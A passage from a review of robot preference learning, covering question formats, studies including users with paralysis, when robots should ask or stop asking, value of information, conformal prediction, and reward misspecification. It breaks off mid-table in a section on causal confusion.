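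The study compared equal numbers of questions, but a question with a follow-up requires two answers, so 20 questions can require 40 answers. Feature questions also work only if the features have names that people understand, such as "distance from the laptop". The compressed numbers that describe a robot's voice have no such names.

### Saying what should change

A user can make a comparison in words after watching only one trajectory, by saying something like "move farther from the stove". Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, built a system that learns a reward function from such remarks.

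The system first learns to connect words to motions. It represents both trajectories and sentences as lists of numbers, so that the list for "move faster" gives the direction from slower trajectories to faster ones. It trains on pairs of trajectories with sentences that describe how they differ. For the real robot, the researchers collected 321 trajectories and used a language model to expand the descriptions to 496 sentences.

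When a user makes a remark, the system adds the numbers representing it to those representing the trajectory being shown, which gives an imaginary improved trajectory. It then infers that the user prefers this trajectory to the original, and prefers this improvement to others they could have asked for. The second inference is why a remark can provide more than one bit of information. If someone asks for more distance from the stove, for example, the robot can infer that distance probably matters more to them than speed.

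Ten people tested the system with a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon in a toy kitchen without hitting a pan. Each gave 20 remarks and, in a separate session, made 20 pairwise comparisons. Half started with remarks and half with comparisons. Their average survey score was 23.9% higher for language. They also spent 11.3% less time per question with language, even though they had to type. That saving is small given that comparisons required watching twice as many trajectories, so finding and typing the words must have used up much of the time gained. Hirota and colleagues expect speech to widen the gap.

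| Participants who found the format | Language | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Participants also rated the robot's best trajectory after every five questions, and over the whole session these ratings were higher for language (p < 0.05). But the system chose trajectories at random for both formats, so the study does not show how language compares with pairs chosen by information gain. The same ten people had just used language to improve the robot's motions in an earlier study, which may have biased them. In a third study, with ten participants, choosing trajectories by information gain instead of at random raised survey scores for language feedback by 8.31%, but the improvement in learning was not statistically significant.

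The system can interpret only remarks about the kinds of objects it was trained on. Each remark should concern one feature and needs to make an explicit comparison. "Be careful around that stove" is natural advice to a robot, but it doesn't specify whether to slow down or keep away.

### A study with people who have paralysis

Answering many questions is especially hard for somebody who tires easily or has trouble using a mouse. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) tested three ways of asking with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis from causes such as stroke and spinal cord injury. Participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching items for a meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. The researchers wanted to know how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how far away it should stay.

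In the questionnaire, participants picked a level for each setting in seven parts of the task. In the pairwise format, they compared configurations two at a time, and full coverage required 153 comparisons. In the language format, they watched the task in phases and said or typed whatever they thought.

| Format | Average time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | completed |
| Free language | 6 min 16 s | completed, in 4 to 226 words |
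| Every pair | 30 min (the limit) | about 41 of 153 comparisons |

Free language scored better than pairwise comparison on all six scales of the NASA questionnaire. Its advantage over the ordinary questionnaire is less clear. Participants found language less mentally and physically demanding and felt they performed better with it, but it took about two minutes longer and had slightly higher average scores for effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute those two scores to one participant who was exhausted after doing the pairwise comparisons immediately before. Without that person, language scored better on both. The researchers prefer language mainly because someone has to write a new questionnaire for every new robot ability.

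These results are weak evidence about well-chosen preference questions, because comparing every pair is the most laborious way to use comparisons. Eighteen options form 153 pairs, but a knockout contest finds the best option in 17 comparisons, even without a model of what the user cares about. The knockout assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Shankar and colleagues deliberately avoided this assumption, since real preferences can violate it.

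They also argue that even well-chosen pairs would demand too much of these users, but they did not test this. Their participants took about 44 seconds per comparison. At that speed, a method using well-chosen pairs would have to finish within eight questions to be as quick as free language. That is possible for a simple task, but not for most of the tasks in the previous section.

The study also does not show which format led to the best robot behaviour. Language models turned each participant's comments into rules for the robot, and participants and occupational therapists rated the rules highly. But the researchers could not compare them with the results of the pairwise format because nobody had finished it. The language format also only works for people who can speak or type, as all ten participants could.

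### Showing the person what the robot has learned

People learn something about the robot from the questions it asks. Suppose the coffee robot has already learned that the user wants the cup kept away from the laptop, and now needs to learn whether the same is true of the person at the table. It could ask the user to choose between the straight path and the detour around the person, or between the detour around the laptop and the detour around both. In each pair, the paths differ only in their distance from the person, so either question gives the robot the same information. But both paths in the first question take the coffee close to the laptop, so the user may conclude that the robot has learned nothing. The second question is less likely to give that impression because both of its paths avoid the laptop.

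Habibian and colleagues built this idea into the choice of questions. They assume that people expect the robot to know about features that stay the same across the options and to be unsure about features that vary. The robot summarises what it has learned as the average and the spread of the features in the trajectories it would now perform. A question is revealing if its options have a similar average and spread. The robot then chooses the question with the highest value of

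information gain + λ × the probability the person would give to what the robot has really learned

The designer sets λ, which determines how much the robot cares about being understood.

Unlike in the coffee example, informing the robot and informing the person often conflict. Habibian and colleagues describe a robot that knows it should stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question for the robot might compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that leaves them unstacked, which makes the robot look unsure about stacking. A purely revealing question, chosen only to show the person what the robot knows, might compare two paths that both stack the dishes and both rise and fall along the way. If their average height is the same, the robot learns nothing about height from the answer. A compromise compares a path that stays low with one that starts high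 and comes down in time to stack the dishes. In simulations, the robot learned about as slowly from purely revealing questions as from random ones, but it learned about as quickly from the compromise as from purely informative questions.

In the first of two studies with a real Fetch arm, ten people answered eight questions per task. They found the mixed questions easier, more revealing and better focused than purely informative ones (p < .01 for each). The robot's learned behaviour matched their wishes about equally well with both kinds of question, although ten people could be too few to reveal a modest difference.

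The second study, with ten new participants, tested whether this understanding was useful. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 mixed questions, participants recognised that it had not learned this, but after purely informative questions they were unsure about everything, even the things it had learned. In another task, participants could stop the questions and put the robot to work when they thought it was ready. It was typically ready after two to four answers. Participants stopped after about six mixed questions, but with purely informative questions they answered all 12 and never felt confident enough to stop. Mixed questions therefore roughly halved the number of answers people gave, though not by making the robot learn faster.

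Some participants in the first study did not know which part of a question to focus on, for example when one option got the height right and the other got the stacking right. Habibian and colleagues suspect that a robot should vary one preference at a time when a question is meant to gather information, even if it can safely vary several when the question is only meant to show what the robot has learned.

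Dennler and colleagues tackled the same problem by making the options visibly better over time. Their method, CMA-ES-IG, combines information gain and evolutionary search, as described in the previous section. Fourteen people taught a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught a small social robot gestures for happiness, sadness and anger. The participants tried all three ways of choosing options and rated each from 0 to 8 for how much the robot adapted and how easy it was to use. They also ranked the methods, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for last.

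| Method | Adaptation | Ease | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES alone | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain alone | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG did significantly better than both information gain and CMA-ES alone on adaptation and in the ranking. On ease, it did significantly better than CMA-ES alone, whose options tended to look alike, but not significantly better than information gain. So participants preferred CMA-ES-IG to information gain because they could see the robot improve, not because its questions were clearly easier. All the participants were university students, and Dennler and colleagues note that people with limited mobility, who might benefit most from such robots, still need to try the method.

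### Letting a language model choose the question

In the usual choice model, a question is hard when the options have similar rewards. This leaves out other difficulties, such as a difference in speed too small for a person to see. A large language model might predict difficulty better because its training text includes a great deal about what people notice and care about.

In *MAPLE*, Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) use a language model to turn comments in ordinary language and answers to conventional comparisons into probabilities over the preferences the user might have. The language model also helps the system pick questions that are both informative and easy to answer. The researchers tested MAPLE on two benchmarks, one involving planning vehicle routes on OpenStreetMap, and report that it learned faster and improved people's ability to answer.

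Road routes are a favourable case because a sentence can describe most of what matters about them, such as tolls, scenery or travel time. Two arm motions may differ only by a slight hesitation near the user's face, which a language model would miss if it were given only a list of features. Predictions of how hard robot motions are to compare should therefore be checked against how long people take to answer and how often they answer "about equal".

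### On the robot, on video or in simulation

The robot can perform the options, or the user can watch recordings or simulations of them. Performing them takes longer because the arm has to carry out the motions one after another and return to its starting position each time, and somebody may have to put the cup back. With videos, the user can watch two motions side by side, pause and replay them, and the robot does not need to be in the room.

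Screens are also safer, as Merker and colleagues found when they needed to show unacceptable trajectories. But on a screen, the user cannot feel how close the arm comes. Hot coffee passing 20 centimetres from a hand may look fine on video but be alarming in person. Shankar and colleagues reduced this problem by filming the robot from above and from the user's point of view.

It is unclear how much realism people need. Shankar and colleagues consider video adequate for simple tasks. Among other work, they cite a meta-analysis by Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, which combined 34 studies of robots that were or were not in the room with the participant. A University of Michigan article on this line of research, *Do robots need bodies?* (Hindi, 2026), answers "it depends". Virtual reality and screens save money and effort, but researchers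 had not established whether people experience them in the same way, so *Virtual reality check*, by Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme, compared a museum robot in both formats and in the real world.

These comparisons concern general impressions of a robot, such as trust or how human it seems. The narrower issue for preference questions is whether a person who picks the wider detour on a screen would pick it again with the arm in front of them. The answer probably depends on the feature. A video shows well enough whether the dishes end up stacked, but speed and distance from the body are harder to judge without being there. A robot could therefore ask most questions on a screen and perform the options itself only for speed and distance, after earlier answers have ruled out the dangerous options.

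## Deciding when to ask and when to stop asking

As a robot learns what a user wants, it usually learns less from each new question, but the user takes about as long to answer. At some point the robot should stop asking and start the task. Most of the experiments described so far fixed the number of questions in advance, so the robot didn't have to decide when to stop. A robot in somebody's home needs a rule for stopping, and if it can also ask in the middle of a job, it needs a rule for when to interrupt.

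### A price for each question

In their work on combining demonstrations with questions, Bıyık and colleagues give every question a cost and subtract it from the information gain, which is the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty:

net gain = information gain − cost

The robot picks the question with the highest net gain and stops asking if even that gain is negative. The penalty subtracted for each question can represent the time an answer takes, the number of similar questions the user has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. The robot may therefore choose a slightly less informative question if it is quicker to answer.

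In the coffee example, once the user has chosen to avoid the laptop and then the person, the robot gives "both" a probability of 90.25%, "the laptop only" and "the person only" 4.75% each, and "neither" 0.25%. Its best third question is a choice between the straight path and the very slow route that only a user who cares about both would accept, which gains 0.292 bits. If the robot asks only questions that gain more than 0.3 bits, it asks the first two, which gain 0.714 bits each, and then stops.

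Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that this is the best time to stop. It relies on answers overlapping, so that a question asked later adds, on average, no more information than it would if asked now. This is true for a list of questions fixed in advance, but a robot that chooses each question after hearing the last answer can do better. In the coffee example, there is a 14% chance that the user refuses the slow route. "Both", "the laptop only" and "the person only" would then each be 33% likely, and a question about the laptop would gain 0.657 bits. Including this possibility raises the expected net gain from asking the third question from −0.008 to about 0.04 bits. The rule therefore makes the robot stop slightly too early here, although the loss is small.

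### Turning seconds into bits

Deciding what a question should cost is much harder. Bıyık and colleagues tested their rule on four simulated tasks, with a cost that favoured questions in which one feature differed far more than the others. To set the overall level of the cost, they simulated 100 users and chose the level that would have stopped the questions at about the point where learning levelled off. With 100 new simulated users, the rule stopped at nearly the best time, as measured by total information gained minus total cost. This shows that the rule works once somebody has set the cost, but not what cost a real user would choose, because the researchers derived theirs from the robot's learning curve.

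A designer could start from the user's time instead. If a question takes 20 seconds to watch and must yield at least 0.3 bits to be worth asking, one bit is worth 67 seconds. At the same rate, if the robot takes another 45 seconds to compose each question, as in one of Bıyık and colleagues' experiments, each question must yield at least 0.975 bits. The robot would then not ask even the first question about the coffee.

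Annoyance is harder to quantify than time, since a tenth question may bother someone more than the first even if both take 20 seconds. A robot can avoid this problem by letting the user decide when to stop, as Habibian and colleagues did in their study of questions that reveal what the robot has learned. But their participants stopped early only when the questions showed them the robot's progress.

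However, no single exchange rate can be right for every question, because the value of a bit of information depends on what it is about. A bit about whether the user minds coffee near a laptop may prevent an expensive accident, while one about whether they prefer the cup two centimetres higher may be worth nothing to them.

### When the answer changes nothing

Value of information measures how much better the robot's action is likely to be because of an answer. *Value of Information* is also the title of a 2026 paper by Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) on language-model agents, which uses the standard definition:

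value of information = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

The first term is an average over the possible answers. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking and stops asking when no question has a positive value.

Suppose the robot incurs a penalty of 10 for carrying the coffee along any route other than the user's favourite, and no penalty for the favourite. If the probability of "both" is 90.25%, the robot would take the detour around both obstacles, with an expected penalty of 0.975. The table shows what the slow-route question would change, first for a robot that has to carry the coffee and then for one that may decline the job for a penalty of 2.

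| | Must carry the coffee | May decline |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost without asking | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Expected cost if the user accepts the slow route (86%) | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Expected cost if the user refuses it (14%) | 6.724 | 2 |
| Average expected cost with the question | 0.975 | 0.324 |
| Value of the question | 0 | 0.651 |

The question has no value for the robot that must act, because the answer tells it more about the user but doesn't change what it does. If the user accepts the slow route, the robot takes the detour around both. If the user refuses, three kinds of user are equally likely, and that detour is still as good as any other route. The robot that may decline can use the answer, because after a refusal it can leave the cup where it is.

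The information gain is 0.292 bits in both cases. If a robot asked whenever information gain exceeded 0.25 bits, it would ask a question that could not help it. With a threshold of 0.3 bits, it would skip a question that could reduce its penalty by 0.65, about a fifteenth of the penalty for a wrong route. Value of information also depends on the stakes. If the penalty for a wrong route were only 1, declining, with a penalty of 2, would never be worthwhile, and the question would again be worth nothing.

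But calculating the value of one question at a time can also make a robot stop asking too early. Suppose the robot must act, and plans to ask about the laptop if the user refuses the slow route. The second answer raises its chance of choosing correctly from 33% to 62%. The whole plan saves 0.41 and needs 1.14 questions on average, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for each question is less than about 0.36. A robot that looks only one question ahead calculates that the first question has no value, so it never asks it.

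Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method also looks one question ahead, and it still matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which varied the task and the penalty per question. The alternatives were asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the language model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The tasks were guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. One game mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 in that game, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

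Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free because it needs no confidence threshold, but someone still has to decide how many points to award for a correct diagnosis and how many to deduct for each question. For a robot, that means weighing the user's time against spilled coffee, which is easier to think about than weighing seconds against bits of information.

### Asking in the middle of a job

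A robot can start a task while still unsure of some of the person's preferences, and ask only when an answer would affect what it does next. If there is no laptop on the table today, the coffee robot has no reason to ask about laptops.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a robot that decides when to ask questions as it works. Before it is put into use, the robot learns how good each action would be for many possible users. During use, it keeps a belief about which of these users it has. At every step, it considers pairs of possible next actions and works out how each answer the user might give would change its belief and its choice of action. If the expected improvement passes a threshold, the robot asks the user to choose between the two actions.

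A simulated car is held up by a slower one and cannot move left. An impatient user would want it to overtake on the right and a cautious one would want it to slow down, so the car asks. On an empty road, the same uncertainty about the user's patience might make no difference.

The calculation makes two simplifying assumptions. One is that the robot will ask no more questions during the job, which overstates the importance of the present question. The other is that the robot will later act as if it knew what the user wanted, which understates it. Myers and colleagues argue that the two errors partly cancel out, and the method worked well in their experiments. However, they have no theoretical result on how close its timing comes to the best possible.

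Twenty-two people tested the system online against two alternatives, with five simulated drives for each method. One alternative asked at random times, and the other asked whenever the value of the car's best action was very uncertain.

| Method | Questions | Immediate repeats | Speed error | "Asked at important points" (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 8.2 | 0.0 | 7.9% | 5.32 |
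| Uncertainty | 10.3 | 8.5 | 14.7% | 4.00 |
| Random | 8.8 | 1.0 | 11.3% | 4.23 |

The speed error is the difference between the car's average speed and the participant's preferred speed, measured only for participants who cared more about speed than about their lane. The number of repeats shows a problem with letting uncertainty alone trigger a question. If the answer leaves the car just as uncertain, the car asks the same question again at the next step.

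Participants rated the value-of-information method significantly higher than random questions on all five survey items. Their ratings of it differed significantly from those of the uncertainty method only on whether the car asked at important points. The evidence that people noticed better timing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they thought the car drove better.

Myers and colleagues chose each method's threshold to make all three ask about equally often, so the number of questions in this study does not measure what people would tolerate. They also assumed that the user answers immediately, which a driver in city traffic may be unable to do. They suggest predicting valuable questions several steps ahead to give people more time. For robot arms, they warn that people may find it hard to compare two short movements, and propose showing both in a simulator. They ran the method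 on a real Fetch arm pushing a cup, but a simulated expert answered the questions.

### The cost of interrupting again

A question that arrives ten seconds after the last one is more irritating than one that arrives after ten minutes. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, include this in a robot that helps somebody cook. The cost of interrupting is highest just after a question and falls in a straight line until it reaches a minimum:

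cost = highest cost − (highest cost − lowest cost) × time since last question ÷ time to reach the minimum

The robot asks if its uncertainty is greater than this cost multiplied by the logarithm of the number of dishes the person might be making. The logarithm is the greatest uncertainty the robot could have over that many dishes, so at a cost of 0.5, the robot asks if it is more than half as uncertain as it could be.

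Suppose the coffee robot used this rule with a cost that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over a minute. After two answers, it has 0.57 of a possible 2 bits of uncertainty left, or 29%. It would wait 51 seconds, then ask a third question only because time had passed. The interruption would be pointless if the robot had to carry the coffee whatever the answer.

Ghose and colleagues' robot decides whether to ask by comparing its total uncertainty with the penalty for interrupting, although they describe it as weighing the expected information gain against that penalty. The robot considers how much a particular question would reduce its uncertainty only after it has decided to ask. It could therefore interrupt when it is very uncertain but has no good question. Evaluating its best question before deciding whether to ask would prevent this.

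In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot asked an average of 1.9 questions in recipes of about 23 steps. Asking reduced the unnecessary steps it caused per session from 4.9 to 4.1 or 3.1, depending on the language model it used. Its best guess at the dish was correct 75% or 79% of the time, up from 58% without questions. These results support asking a few questions during a job, but the simulated cooks could not get annoyed. Three people from the research group also tried a real robot arm, which needed 12 to 14 seconds of computing time at each step. Ghose and colleagues leave how people feel about the questions to future work.

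Waiting makes an interruption less disruptive, but it can make the answer less useful. Once a robot has carried coffee past a laptop, asking how close it should have gone is pointless. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how an answer's usefulness falls over time for software agents. They removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 task variants, then supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions. Each agent made three attempts, and the researchers estimated the chance that at least one succeeded.

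| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the task was meant to produce | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| Which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% |

These figures come from the set of tasks where timing had the clearest effect. Information about the purpose of the task lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through. Information about the data helped less at first but lost its value more slowly, and providing it at 90% was worse than not providing it at all. Gulati and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much of the work already depends on the missing fact. The same reasoning suggests that a cooking robot should ask which dish the person wants before it asks about the garnish, even if the two questions are equally informative. The percentages probably do not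 carry over to robots, because software can often redo a step, while a robot cannot undo some physical steps, such as mixing ingredients.

### A robot that has just failed

Asking can also help a robot recover from a mistake. If an object slips from its gripper, the robot can act on its own explanation of what went wrong and try again, or ask somebody for one. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) analyzes this choice with explicit costs.

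The right repair costs 1, the price of one retry. The wrong repair costs 10 more, because the robot has to undo it and start over. A question costs 3. The person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful reply, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. If that diagnosis is right with probability p, then

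cost of acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

cost of asking = 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because the expected penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At 80% it should act, because the penalty is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. The two penalties are equal when the robot is right about 59% of the time. If the question itself adds only 1 to the penalty for asking, the robot should ask whenever its accuracy is below 82%. If it adds 6, the threshold drops to 24%, and if it adds 10, the robot should never ask.

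This calculation needs a reliable figure for p, and Pathak and Krishna found that six open vision-language models could not supply one. These models take in images and text and answer in text. The researchers simulated thousands of failures with known causes and tested whether the models could diagnose them from camera images. On grasping failures, no model did better than always guessing the most common cause. The models' stated confidence was also unreliable. One gave 50 out of 100 on every grasping failure, and another gave 100 even when it answered that the cause could not be determined.

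Even that answer often depended on the order of the options. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that the researchers checked, the models chose the option saying that the cause could not be determined in 78% to 100% of cases when it came last, but in only 0% to 6% when it came first. If a designer used this answer as the signal to ask for help, the robot's requests would depend mostly on the order of the options.

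The models also largely failed to account for the stated penalty for asking a question. As it rose from 1 to 10, three models still asked every time, and none switched to acting on its own when the penalty became too high. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend that designers measure the robot's accuracy on past failures and use that figure and the stated penalties to decide when it should ask.

Sometimes the robot can check its own sensors instead of asking a person. When an object slipped, image classifiers identified the cause at most 55% of the time, but a classifier that used force readings from the wrist and gripper was right 99% of the time. Four of the six models beat the guessing baseline once they received a ten-line text summary of the force readings, though they were right only about half the time. Reading the sensors was the best choice for four models when it carried a penalty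 of 0.5 and a question carried a penalty of 6 or more.

When the models asked, their final accuracy rose to between 70% and 81%, close to the reliability of the scripted person who answered. But that person used the same words as the robot's list of causes. In a follow-up test with more natural answers, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for one model and from 77% to 48% for another, while two others held steady. The value of a question therefore depends on whether the robot can understand an ordinary answer, and it might be lower still with real people. The study also used fairly small models in simulation, so larger ones may diagnose failures or judge their own accuracy better.

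### Asking when more than one option remains

Another approach sets a limit on how often the robot may be wrong, instead of a penalty for each question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A language model provides candidate actions and a probability for each, and KnowNo keeps the plausible ones. The robot acts if only one is left and asks for help if there are more.

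KnowNo decides which actions are plausible using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a probability cutoff from past examples. Suppose the designer has 99 scenes with a known right action and wants the plausible set to include the right action 90% of the time. They list the probability that the language model gave to the right action in each scene and use the tenth lowest as the cutoff. If that is 25%, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 25%.

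Suppose the model now gives the four coffee routes probabilities of 90.25%, 4.75%, 4.75% and 0.25%. Only one passes the cutoff, so the robot acts. If the model had done worse on the 99 scenes, the cutoff might have been 4%, which would leave three routes, and the robot would ask. The method thus corrects for an overconfident model and doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right action at least as often as the designer requested, averaged over new scenes of the same kind as the examples. If the person always picks the right action when it is in the set, the robot also acts correctly at least that often. The guarantee does not hold if the user's kitchen differs systematically from the example scenes. It also does not set a minimum for how often the robot is right when it acts alone. For example, a robot with a 90% guarantee might act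 alone in 20% of scenes. If the set lacked the right action in 10% of scenes, and the robot acted alone in all of those, half of its unaided actions would be wrong.

As Pathak and Krishna point out, KnowNo guarantees coverage but does not find the policy with the lowest loss. A robot with a 90% target would treat a misplaced spoon and spilled hot coffee alike unless the designer set separate targets for them. In return, the designer does not need to assign a value to anybody's attention, though a stricter target still means more questions.

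Later work has tried to get the same guarantee with fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) accounts for the conformal step while training the language model, so that the model puts more of its probability on fewer actions. In its experiments, this led to smaller sets and fewer requests for help than the alternatives. But the method cannot remove real ambiguity. If somebody asks for "the bowl" and there are two, a well-trained model should still leave both in the set.

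*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies calibrated sets to a robot that samples several possible motions and uses a vision-language model to judge them. It warns that when the model's probabilities are poor, the sets become too large and the robot asks too often. The paper reports that after the probabilities were improved before the conformal step, the robot needed less help and its sets still usually contained the right answer. The third option, learning, is for a robot that lacks the right skill. If every motion the robot samples puts a block into the same hole and the user wanted another hole, asking the user to choose among those motions would not help, so the robot needs to learn a new one.

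### Several robots and one person

Each question takes up the user's time, and when one person looks after several robots, it also delays their answers to the other robots. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses this problem for software agents. In its model, an agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it, ask the person, or get on with work that does not depend on it. The model assigns separate penalties to notifying the person, to the time they take to answer, and to each period that a task remains unfinished.

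Wang and colleagues prove that no system that sets each agent's priority from its own situation alone can always find the best order. For example, suppose a person can answer one question a minute. Robot A has two minutes of other work before it needs its answer, and each minute of delay after that adds a penalty of 3. Robot B is already stuck, and each minute of delay adds a penalty of 1. The person should answer B first, since A can wait a minute without penalty.

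Adding robot C, which is in the same situation as A, moves A ahead of B even though nothing about A or B has changed. If the person still starts with B, either A or C gets its answer a minute late, for a penalty of 3. If they answer A and C first, B waits two extra minutes, for a penalty of 2.

An agent with other work to do can also benefit from asking earlier, because the person can answer while it works. A coffee robot could ask about the laptop while it fills the cup, instead of waiting until it reaches the table. If it finds the answer in its own records before the person replies, it can withdraw the question, and the person has lost only the moment spent noticing the notification.

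Finding the best plan takes too much computation when there are many agents, so Wang and colleagues calculate how much the agents in each pair would delay each other and use this to estimate a plan's cost. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, the method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It reduced costs by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

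These savings depend on the assumptions that the person always answers correctly and that the system knows how likely each search is to succeed and how often the person is available. The model also ignores the effort of switching between tasks. Someone who answers a question about coffee and then one about laundry has to work out what each robot is doing, so a real household might do better to group questions from the same robot, even if another robot has to wait a little longer.

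## Checking what was learned before the robot acts

A robot can be nearly certain about what a user wants and still be wrong. Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the reward functions on the robot's list, so if the right one is not there, the wrong ones share its place. This happens when the list lacks a feature that the user cares about. The robot can also go wrong if two features always changed together in the options, if it misjudged how reliably the user answers, or if the user has changed their mind. (Teaching can also leave a known feature underspecified, a gap that Merker and colleagues detect from the demonstrations themselves.)

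### The cup that tilts

Suppose the coffee user wants the cup kept away from the laptop and also loses a point whenever the arm tilts the cup, but the robot has no feature for tilt. The robot asks several questions, each comparing a path past the laptop with a detour around it. Every path has a 50% chance of including a tilt.

| Which path tilts the cup | How often this happens | User picks the detour |
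|---|---|---|
| both or neither | 50% | 95% |
| only the path past the laptop | 25% | over 99.9% |
| only the detour | 25% | 5% |

Overall, the user picks the detour 74% of the time, while the robot expected 95%. After 20 answers, about 15 favour the detour. The robot is still almost certain that the user cares about the laptop, which is true. But it treats the other five or so answers as mistakes, and it may go on to carry a tilted cup around the laptop.

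This user just looks careless to the robot, because the rationality coefficient that best fits their answers is about 2.1, not the 5.9 that the robot assumed. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had the robot estimate this coefficient together with the weights. If the estimate is low for every possible set of weights, nothing on the robot's list explains what the person did, and the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the input.

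Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf down to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When participants avoided the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights and a high coefficient. When they kept the cup away from their bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the coefficient was low for every set of weights. But the test failed for some demonstrations when the person was in a different position. Some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently concluded that the person cared about the laptop.

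Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a poor model of how people choose. A robot that uses preference questions could get another clue by asking exactly the same question twice, some time apart. The user who minds tilt would repeat their answer 93% of the time, because the same path tilts the cup both times. A user who picks the detour 74% of the time because of random mistakes would repeat their answer only 61% of the time. A user who answers repeated questions consistently, but answers unpredictably across questions the robot treats as equivalent, is probably reacting to something the robot does not model.

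The solution is to add the missing feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) calls the mismatch between the robot's features and the user's concerns "representation misalignment", and points to recent systems that let users edit the list of features directly. If the feature is hard to describe, the user can show it with a feature trace, a motion that starts where the feature is strong and ends where it is weak. For tilt, the user would start with the cup at an angle and bring it upright. A neural network then learns a measure that falls steadily along each trace. Once the robot can measure tilt, it can reinterpret the 20 old answers, so the user doesn't have to start again.

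### Right answers for the wrong reason

A missing feature is harder to notice when it always varies together with a known one. If every detour around the laptop also keeps the cup level, a user who cares only about tilt would give answers consistent with protecting the laptop. The mistake would show only in a new scene, such as one without the laptop, where the robot would no longer avoid the path that tilts the cup.

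Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that learning a reward from preferences can go badly wrong even with plenty of data. They trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks, using a known reward function to generate the answers. They then tested the networks on comparisons held back from training. Finally, they trained a robot by trial and error to maximize either the learned reward or the true one.

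| Task | Held-back pairs predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon further back therefore looked as good as moving it closer to the mouth, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad behaviour higher than the correct behaviour.

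Held-back pairs could not reveal the problem because they came from the same kinds of trajectory as the training pairs. A robot that looks for the highest score soon produces different kinds of trajectory. Tien and colleagues tried penalising the robot for departing from the training data, but its performance got even worse. Mistaken answers also made the robot's behaviour worse, while accuracy on held-back pairs stayed high.

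A weighted sum of a few features allows fewer such surprises than a neural network does. If the coffee robot's list includes both tilt and distance from the laptop, a robot that chooses questions by information gain will also look for a pair of paths that separates them, but it can only find one if the available trajectories include such a pair.

In the more recent *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ask the person for both a choice and a reason in ordinary language, such as "the cube is larger". Their system, ReCouPLe, represents the trajectory and the reason as lists of numbers, then splits the trajectory's list into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a part that does not. In the stricter of its two versions, training makes the matching part explain the choice and pushes the other part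 to contribute equally to both options.

In their tests, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for some tasks and always blue for others. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often the stricter version and an ordinary preference model predicted the right choice from camera images when the task was to pick up a cube.

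| Training | Same colours | Swapped colours |
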